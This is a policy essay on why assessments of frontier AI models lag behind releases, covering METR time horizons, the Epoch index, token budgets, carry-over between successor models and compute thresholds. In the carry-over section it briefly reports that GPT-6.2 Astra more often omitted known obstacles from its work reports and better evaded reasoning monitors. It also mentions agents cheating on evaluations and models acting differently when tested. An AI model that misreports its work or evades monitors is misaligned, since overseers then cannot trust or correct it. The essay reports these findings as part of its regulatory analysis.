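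In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measure the gap in capability instead of months. They used a language model to select, from 112,303 candidate papers, 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, they took the most capable model tested and looked up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models of different dates can be compared (GPT-5 scores 150). They then subtracted the tested model's score from that of the best model publicly available when the paper's researchers ran their tests.

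The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18% of the papers available in full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model had a median gap of just 3.52 points. When they assumed a one-year delay for the undated papers, the overall median fell to 3.83, and when they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. The median was positive under every assumption they tried.

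The 10-point gap already existed on the day of testing because researchers were using models that were older or cheaper than the best available. The difference between the 180-day and no-delay figures suggests that publication delay adds roughly 4 points by the time a paper appears. Readers may not notice either problem, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

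The two studies are relevant to a rule that relies on the published literature, as a medical regulator's might. Neither measures how long a government takes to test a model. Academics mostly use models already on sale, and few are trying to inform a decision about release.

Waiting for that literature does provide more detailed evidence, at least on some subjects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared 186 reports developers issued when releasing models with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

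Part of that difference comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, while the researchers found the outside studies by searching for those subjects. They did not measure delays in days, and they left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. Still, a regulator who reads only what a developer publishes on release day will find little about these social effects. Waiting for outside studies will not fill every gap, because only the developer knows some facts, such as how much it paid the people who labeled its data.

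### Why more evaluators do not make a finding arrive sooner

A government that falls behind can hire more evaluators, which solves one problem and leaves another. Suppose that each review takes one team 30 days, that a new model appears every 10 days, and that evaluators get access on release day. Three teams are then exactly enough:

| Model | Released | Reviewed by | Finding published | Model released that day |
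|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Team 1 | Day 30 | D |
| B | Day 10 | Team 2 | Day 40 | E |
| C | Day 20 | Team 3 | Day 50 | F |
| D | Day 30 | Team 1 | Day 60 | G |

A team is available for every model, so no backlog forms. But the finding about model A appears on the day the developer releases model D, its third successor, and the same thing happens with every later model.

With only two teams, the regulator would also fall behind. Every 30 days, the teams would finish two reviews while three new models appeared, so the queue would grow by one. After a year, a newly released model would wait about six months for a free team, and its finding would arrive seven months after release. Hiring a third team before the queue formed would prevent this wait. Adding more teams after that would not shorten the 30-day review itself, as long as each team reviewed a separate model.

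To shorten the delay, the regulator has to organize the work differently. If all three teams worked on model A together and could divide the review perfectly, they would do the same total amount of work but finish in 10 days, just as its first successor appeared. In practice some steps have to follow others, since evaluators cannot investigate a strange result until they have seen it. The regulator can also begin the review before release or, as people who call for slower development propose, lengthen the interval between models.

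Real release intervals are longer than 10 days for at least one developer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, had Mythos 5 on the market by June and launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. These releases were two or three months apart, so a 30-day review that began on release day would usually end well before the next model arrived. By this count, the second premise is false for evaluators who have prompt access. The interval is shorter for a regulator who follows the whole industry. If five developers each released a model every 75 days, a new one would appear every 15 days on average. Two teams could keep up, and each finding would still arrive 45 days before the same developer's next model.

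The result changes if time is counted from when staff start using a model internally. Suppose staff use each of these models for 60 days before release, and the government reviews it during the last 30. The finding arrives on release day and describes the newest publicly available model for the next 75 days. But staff start using the successor 15 days after that release, and from then on the finding no longer describes the most capable model inside the company, the one that matters most for METR's worries about theft and sabotage.

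### How far capabilities move during a review

Defenders of model-by-model regulation can object that counting releases exaggerates the problem. Many releases are smaller, cheaper or slightly improved versions of a model that evaluators already know, and a price cut does not make a finding out of date. On this view, the relevant interval is the time between real gains in capability. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a new model family replaces the last one every six to nine months. If only those changes count, a finding from a 30-day review stays current for at least five months.

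This is a good objection to the example with a model every 10 days, since two of model A's three successors might be trivial variants. It is weaker as a general defense, because a release's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. A regulator who skipped minor versions would have skipped the version of Mythos Preview that the British institute tested in May, which was officially not a new model but completed a network that no earlier model had completed.

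A regulator can compare the length of a review with the speed at which capabilities grow, which avoids relying on model names. In May 2026 the British institute estimated that models' performance on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, performance rises by about 7% in the 14 days that companies wanted for the American review, by 16% in the 30 days they got, and by 55% in the 90 days of the earlier draft. The institute's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling time of eight months, which gives about 9% in 30 days and 29% in 90.

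These percentages describe an average trend in one field. Progress comes in jumps, so any 30-day period may bring no gain or a very large one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, and the institute did not know whether they marked a lasting acceleration. It had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and it expected models to do better with a higher limit.

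Even a rough growth rate lets a regulator set a deadline in terms of capability. Suppose officials decide that a cyber finding remains useful until the frontier has moved 25% beyond the model tested. They have about 46 days if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about 78 if it is eight months. A 30-day review fits within either limit if it starts promptly. If evaluators get access only after staff have used the model for two months, the 46-day limit passes before the review begins, and the 78-day limit passes before it ends.

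## Whether a finding about one model holds for the next

The argument's third premise is that carry-over is low, where carry-over is the degree to which a finding about one model remains true of a changed version or a successor. Carry-over could be high if the successor closely resembles its predecessor, or if it differs by an amount that a trend line predicts. Even if old findings no longer hold, evaluators may be able to rerun the same test on each new model quickly enough that the regulator always has a current result.

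### Successors that resemble their predecessors

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a fair test of whether findings carry over between similar models, because its name suggests a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compared the two in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, and found that they performed similarly on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The card also lists differences, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also saw the model's resistance to jailbreaks get worse, and responded by adjusting what the model refuses.

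GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A regulator who applied findings about the older model to the newer one would have been right about most of its behavior but would have misjudged a capability that triggers action under OpenAI's own safety policy.

A finding that a model cannot do something is especially likely not to hold for the next model. METR asked six models to improve on the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the training, but METR checked the results and attributed the difference to chance. Two later models from the same companies, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and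 1.5%. Those gains are small, but METR roughly estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each percentage point.

Findings about what a model can do last longer, because a successor usually keeps its predecessor's skills. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite. A regulator can therefore presume that a general ability persists, but should not assume the same for every task on a checklist.

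### How METR measures a time horizon

If each new model differs from its predecessor by a steady amount, a regulator could estimate the new model's ability by adding the expected growth to the last finding. This requires a common scale for models released at different times. The best known is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

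METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve can be written as

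p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is about the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%.

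A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The people METR times have little background on each task, like new hires, so someone who already knows the project would need less time. A model's success rate at its 50% horizon also varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

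The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR, in its update of November 20, 2026, put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with the frontier horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

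### How the capabilities index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects than METR's tasks do. It also compares a wider range of models than any ordinary benchmark can, because the weakest models all fail a hard test and the strongest all pass an easy one. Models released around the same time have usually been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and the index uses this overlap to place old and new models on one scale.

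Epoch AI, a research organization, uses the overlap to estimate an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* and steepness *a* for each benchmark. It assumes that a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the available marks. Epoch then fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

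A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under the five-point rule, those rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's own figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule itself comes from METR's measurements.

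### Where the trend lines held and where they failed

The time horizon was a good guide to the overall pace in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's estimates from early in the year, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, also works out to almost exactly tenfold a year. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figure shows no slowdown so far. ErnestScribbler (2026) tried a different method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

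A forecaster has to choose which period of past progress to extrapolate from. In April 2026 Lee assumed that the length of tasks models can complete would double every six or seven months, and expected models to manage 40-hour tasks some time in 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used a doubling time of four months and suggested that models could complete tasks lasting days during 2026. Both started from roughly the same 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6. After seven months, the task length would be 24 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 40 hours with a four-month one. The faster assumption was right, but a regulator in April could not have known that the recent rate would last.

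A single model can also depart from a trend that describes the average well. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the extended trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was 1 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. A regulator relying on the trend would have forecast Opus 4.7 well but underestimated Mythos Preview, the model that led to an executive order.

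Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a jump is a one-time event, because they can fit a trend only to the released models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that account. METR, which had access to their scores, estimated that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

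Forecasts of narrower abilities have done worse. *Think Fast* estimated how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When the researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra, its horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Specialists close to the data can also be too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts for software engineering made in mid-January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

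### Why a good trend may still be a poor finding

To apply a threshold, regulators need to know a model's level of capability, which time horizons measure less reliably than the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date on which models cross a threshold by more than four months.

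Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in models' horizons across that range may be an artifact of the scale.

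It is also unclear what either scale measures. Naam compares METR's tasks with records of how researchers use AI inside the companies. Agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas estimates based on the capabilities index would put the figure at hours. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on Epoch's own work tasks, although the two top Epoch's index. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

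Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a horizon as a description of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent can check whether an exploit works, and models have improved fastest on work that can be checked this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. The scales are therefore probably a better guide to hacking than to dangers that depend on judgment, or on laboratory skill, which neither METR's tasks nor most benchmarks measure.

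Agents' results on messy work are also changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of the increase may be due to researchers delegating different tasks. Even so, an assessment made in March would have been out of date by October.

### Rerunning the test

Given these errors, a regulator would do better to measure each new model than to predict its results. Rerunning an existing test is fairly quick. METR can in principle complete the roughly 1,000 runs needed to measure a time horizon in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, staff have to adjust the scaffolding to the new model, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Two weeks is still much shorter than the two or three months between Anthropic's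 recent flagship releases. But METR has limited staff and skips some models. Its list of recent models without a measured horizon has included Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

The bigger obstacle is saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of their abilities. Lee traces this in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can hardly rise further legitimately, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

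Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam as a much harder replacement and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. According to Lee, the leading model had reached 44.7% by April 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam can still separate strong models, but top scores have risen through most of its range in under two years.

METR's measure saturates differently, in that its estimate keeps rising but becomes far less certain. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the fit needs short tasks that the model solves and long ones that it fails. The longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. With so few failures at that end, very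 different curves fit the data. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the model's horizon by 40%.

If a law had imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a regulator could not have determined from an interval of 5 to 66 hours whether Opus 4.6 was covered. Two months later, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. On May 8 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

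The wide intervals do exaggerate the doubt about whether one model is stronger than another. A defender of METR's chart, replying to a critical forum post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models attempt the same tasks, so the differences between them are generally significant. A nearly saturated test can therefore still show that a successor is stronger, but a regulator who wants to rule out a danger needs an upper limit on what the successor can do, which such a test cannot provide.

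Evaluators can add harder tasks, but testing them on people is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs for it. In November, more than six months after the notice about the 16-hour limit, METR released a suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When a test saturates, the time needed to build its replacement adds to the assessment lag, and hiring more people to run the old test does not shorten that delay.

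### How a fixed computing budget hides ability

A test can mislead even before it saturates. Evaluators normally stop an agent after a set number of tokens, and use the same limit for every model so that the comparison is fair. AISI ran models with small and very large token budgets and found that measured ability depends heavily on the limit.

For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, the researchers plotted the time a skilled person would need against the fewest tokens any of the agents had used to solve the task. The two rose together according to a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. On one simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30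 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure each time, whatever the model's skill.

A low token limit holds back newer models the most because they make better use of extra tokens. An older agent that gets stuck may keep repeating the same steps, so extra tokens help it little. A newer one can notice its mistake and try something else. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, frontier performance also rose about 60% more steeply at the higher limit.

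The pace of improvement affects the deadlines that a regulator might set. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber capabilities with the 2.5-million-token limit. At that rate, the frontier moves 25% beyond a tested model in about 46 days. If growth is really 60% steeper, the doubling time is about 2.9 months and the same change takes about 29 days, so a 30-day review would end just too late. The calculation is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

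More tokens do not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work by running a program or trying an exploit, so tests with low token limits underestimate capabilities most in cybersecurity. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and is trying to find the smallest that gives an informative result.

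### "Not found" and "ruled out"

An evaluator who reports that a model showed no dangerous ability may mean only that it failed the tests it took, with the tools and budget it had. The evaluator may also mean that danger was ruled out, so the model would still fail with the best tools and the largest budget anyone is likely to give it. To justify this stronger claim, evaluators need tasks hard enough for the model to fail and evidence that its score had stopped rising as they gave it more tokens. If the score was still rising when they stopped, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which makes it harder still to rule a danger out.

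A finding that no danger was found can become unreliable even if the model stays the same. Better scaffolding may make the model more capable, or a fall in token prices may make a once too expensive attack affordable. A finding that rules out a danger already allows for such changes. It does not automatically apply to the model's successor, but it gives the regulator a known margin of safety, and a trend line can suggest how long that margin will last.

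The token budget used in a test can greatly change the estimate of how soon models will reach a worrying level of ability. Suppose officials become concerned when a model can complete 40-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. In AISI's tests, frontier models given 2.5 million tokens reach that success rate on 2-hour tasks, which is 4.3 doublings short, or 20 months at AISI's published rate. With 50 million tokens, they reach it on 14-hour tasks, only 1.5 doublings short. That leaves seven months at the published rate and between four and five at the steeper one. An official who took the low-budget result as proof of safety would expect it to hold for well over a year, when about half a year is more realistic. Even the larger budget may not be enough to rule out the danger, because AISI saw the latest models improve further with more than 100 million tokens.

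### Old models that people still use

Even if the first three premises are true, and findings concern one model, arrive late and reveal little about its successor, people may still be using the model that was assessed. Some customers stay with an old model when a new version appears, especially if the old one is cheaper or they have built products around it. Gringras and Salahshoor found in their data on research papers that even scientists who study AI often work with models well behind the best available.

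Older models remain powerful after newer ones are released. Anthropic argues that the world would change greatly even if capabilities stayed at their present level. In its first weeks of use by selected partners, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and it remained just as able to find them after Mythos 5 was released. A late finding about a model that is still on sale can lead its developer to add safeguards or withdraw it, either of which would protect people.

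An assessment of a superseded model is even more useful when open-weight models have caught up with it. A company that sells access to a model can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The best open models have also followed the closed ones closely. In Epoch AI's table of index scores, OpenAI's closed model o3, released in April 2025, has 146.8 points. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released that July, has 145.3, a difference well within the margin of error. A six-month assessment of o3 would have described a superseded product, but it would also have given officials a first idea of what anyone with enough hardware could now run indefinitely. The open model would still need its own test, because two models with the same general score can differ in a specific dangerous skill.

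The strength of this reply depends on the danger. If a model can give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon, it is dangerous however many better models exist, so a finding about it stays useful as long as somebody can run it. In cybersecurity, the danger depends more on whether attackers have better tools than defenders. An old model matters less once defenders have used a newer one to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. But repairs take time, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. The reply also doesn't address theft or sabotage involving a developer's newest internal model.

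Officials can also do less with a late finding than with an early one. Before release, a finding that an open-weight model could help make a weapon might persuade the developer to keep the weights private. A month after release, officials can only warn people and strengthen defenses against whatever the model makes possible. They would also have to retest the model periodically as scaffolding improves and tokens get cheaper.

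## Training compute as the test of which models to regulate

Retesting each new model would keep a regulator's findings current, but developers release far more models than evaluators can examine. To choose which ones to test, lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later, because the developer of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may have no duty to test it, and the regulator may never hear of it.

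### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the developer can therefore predict early whether the rules will apply. This matters for duties such as guarding the weights against theft, which have to start before there is a finished model to test.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute too. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform at most about 3×10^14 operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the training run used roughly 2×10^25 operations.

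Compute was also a good guide to what a model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind this. As developers add compute and data in the right proportions, a model's errors in predicting text fall at a rate they can forecast, and models that predict text better have tended to be better at useful work. A government that knew the size of a planned training run could roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. It could also concentrate on the few companies able to pay for a large run and leave everyone else alone.

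### The European and American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in 2025.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category. A smaller model can also qualify if tests show such capabilities or the Commission designates it. In deciding, the Commission can consider the model's benchmark results, its training data and how many people use it.

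California's SB 1047 also used 10^26, but legislators changed the criterion they paired with it. In May 2024 the state senate passed a version covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The first version would have kept covering capable models as they became cheaper to train, but the final one would have exempted any model below the cost threshold, however capable. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but changing the $100 million would have required a new statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, then revived parts of it in a September 2026 order, as reported in CalMatters'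 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### More capability from the same pre-training

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers slow down at agreed levels of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Loss is a more direct measure than compute of what pre-training has achieved. Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why they make a poor limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language report on his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

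| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of the difference came after pre-training, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had by far the best base model but scored lower than both o1 and o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable.

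A threshold on total training compute is harder to evade in this way, because it can include reinforcement learning. But it still treats every operation as equally useful, which is not true of these models. Citing Epoch AI, Transformer reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was much stronger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR found that growth in compute did not cause the more recent speed-up at Anthropic.

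Users can raise a model's ability further without any training at all, as AISI found when it let models use more tokens per task.

Developers can also build on another company's model by distilling it, training on text it generates, or copying methods its maker has shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls these methods "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting. A company that drafts can build a strong model with much less compute than the leader needed, so a threshold based on the leader's compute will tend to miss it.

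### The arithmetic of cheaper training

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and researchers had measured this before any of the thresholds existed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

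The estimate for recent general-purpose models is much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

C = k ln(F) + b

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

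At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7×10^25 a year later and 2.8×10^24 after two years, falling below the European threshold after about 15 months. The central figure is very uncertain, however, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. The table shows how much the results change with the rate, using central estimates from two of the Llama generations as alternatives and the older image-classifier rate for comparison.

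| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 5.9×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | 53 months |
| 4× (Llama 2) | 2.5×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× (average) | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 20× (Llama 3.1) | 5×10^24 | 2.5×10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates, but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for large and small training runs. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but cuts the compute needed by three quarters at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this,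 a developer with a small budget gains less than the table suggests, and the two-year figures are too low.

Ho and colleagues made another simplification that has the opposite effect. They excluded distilled models because much of the compute behind them went into training the teacher model. A regulator cannot exclude them, since they can be dangerous too. I would treat the sixfold figure as a reasonable planning assumption for a year or two and a guess beyond that.

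### Anthropic's compute figures

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, so counting reinforcement learning more broadly would not bring these models above the threshold.

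If SB 1047 had become law with its original threshold of 10^26 training operations, most of these models would not have met its main test. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in the fall of 2026 would match one that needed about 3.6×10^27, or 36 times the threshold, when Newsom vetoed the bill two years earlier.

The disclosure is weaker evidence about the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, points out that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26. The threshold might therefore still have covered Mythos Preview, the model that most alarmed governments in 2026. Anthropic did not give a number for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which ones exceeded the threshold.

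Anthropic called a compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's later law on frontier developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, and says the threshold could impose costs on small developers that large ones can easily absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He had made a similar complaint in October about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, warning that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI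 Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks is right about the cost of training. A run of 10^26 operations cost over $100 million in 2024, so one of 10^25 cost something over $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford even then. But Anthropic's figures weaken his comparison with leading models. If several frontier models used less than 10^26 operations, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, and raising it to around 10^27 to spare startups would also exempt those models.

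### Which operations to count

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers partly because operations seem easy to count. But a rule has to specify which operations to include in a model's total, and the same model can fall above or below the threshold under different reasonable definitions.

Failed runs are the simplest case. If a training run goes wrong after 8×10^25 operations, the developer might return to a copy saved at 5×10^25 and train for another 4×10^25. It would then have performed 1.2×10^26 operations, of which only 9×10^25 contributed to the finished weights. If a rule with a threshold of 10^26 counts every operation, this model exceeds it, while an identical model that a competitor trained without a failure does not. If the rule counts only the operations that contributed to the finished weights, the regulator has to accept the developer's account of which ones did.

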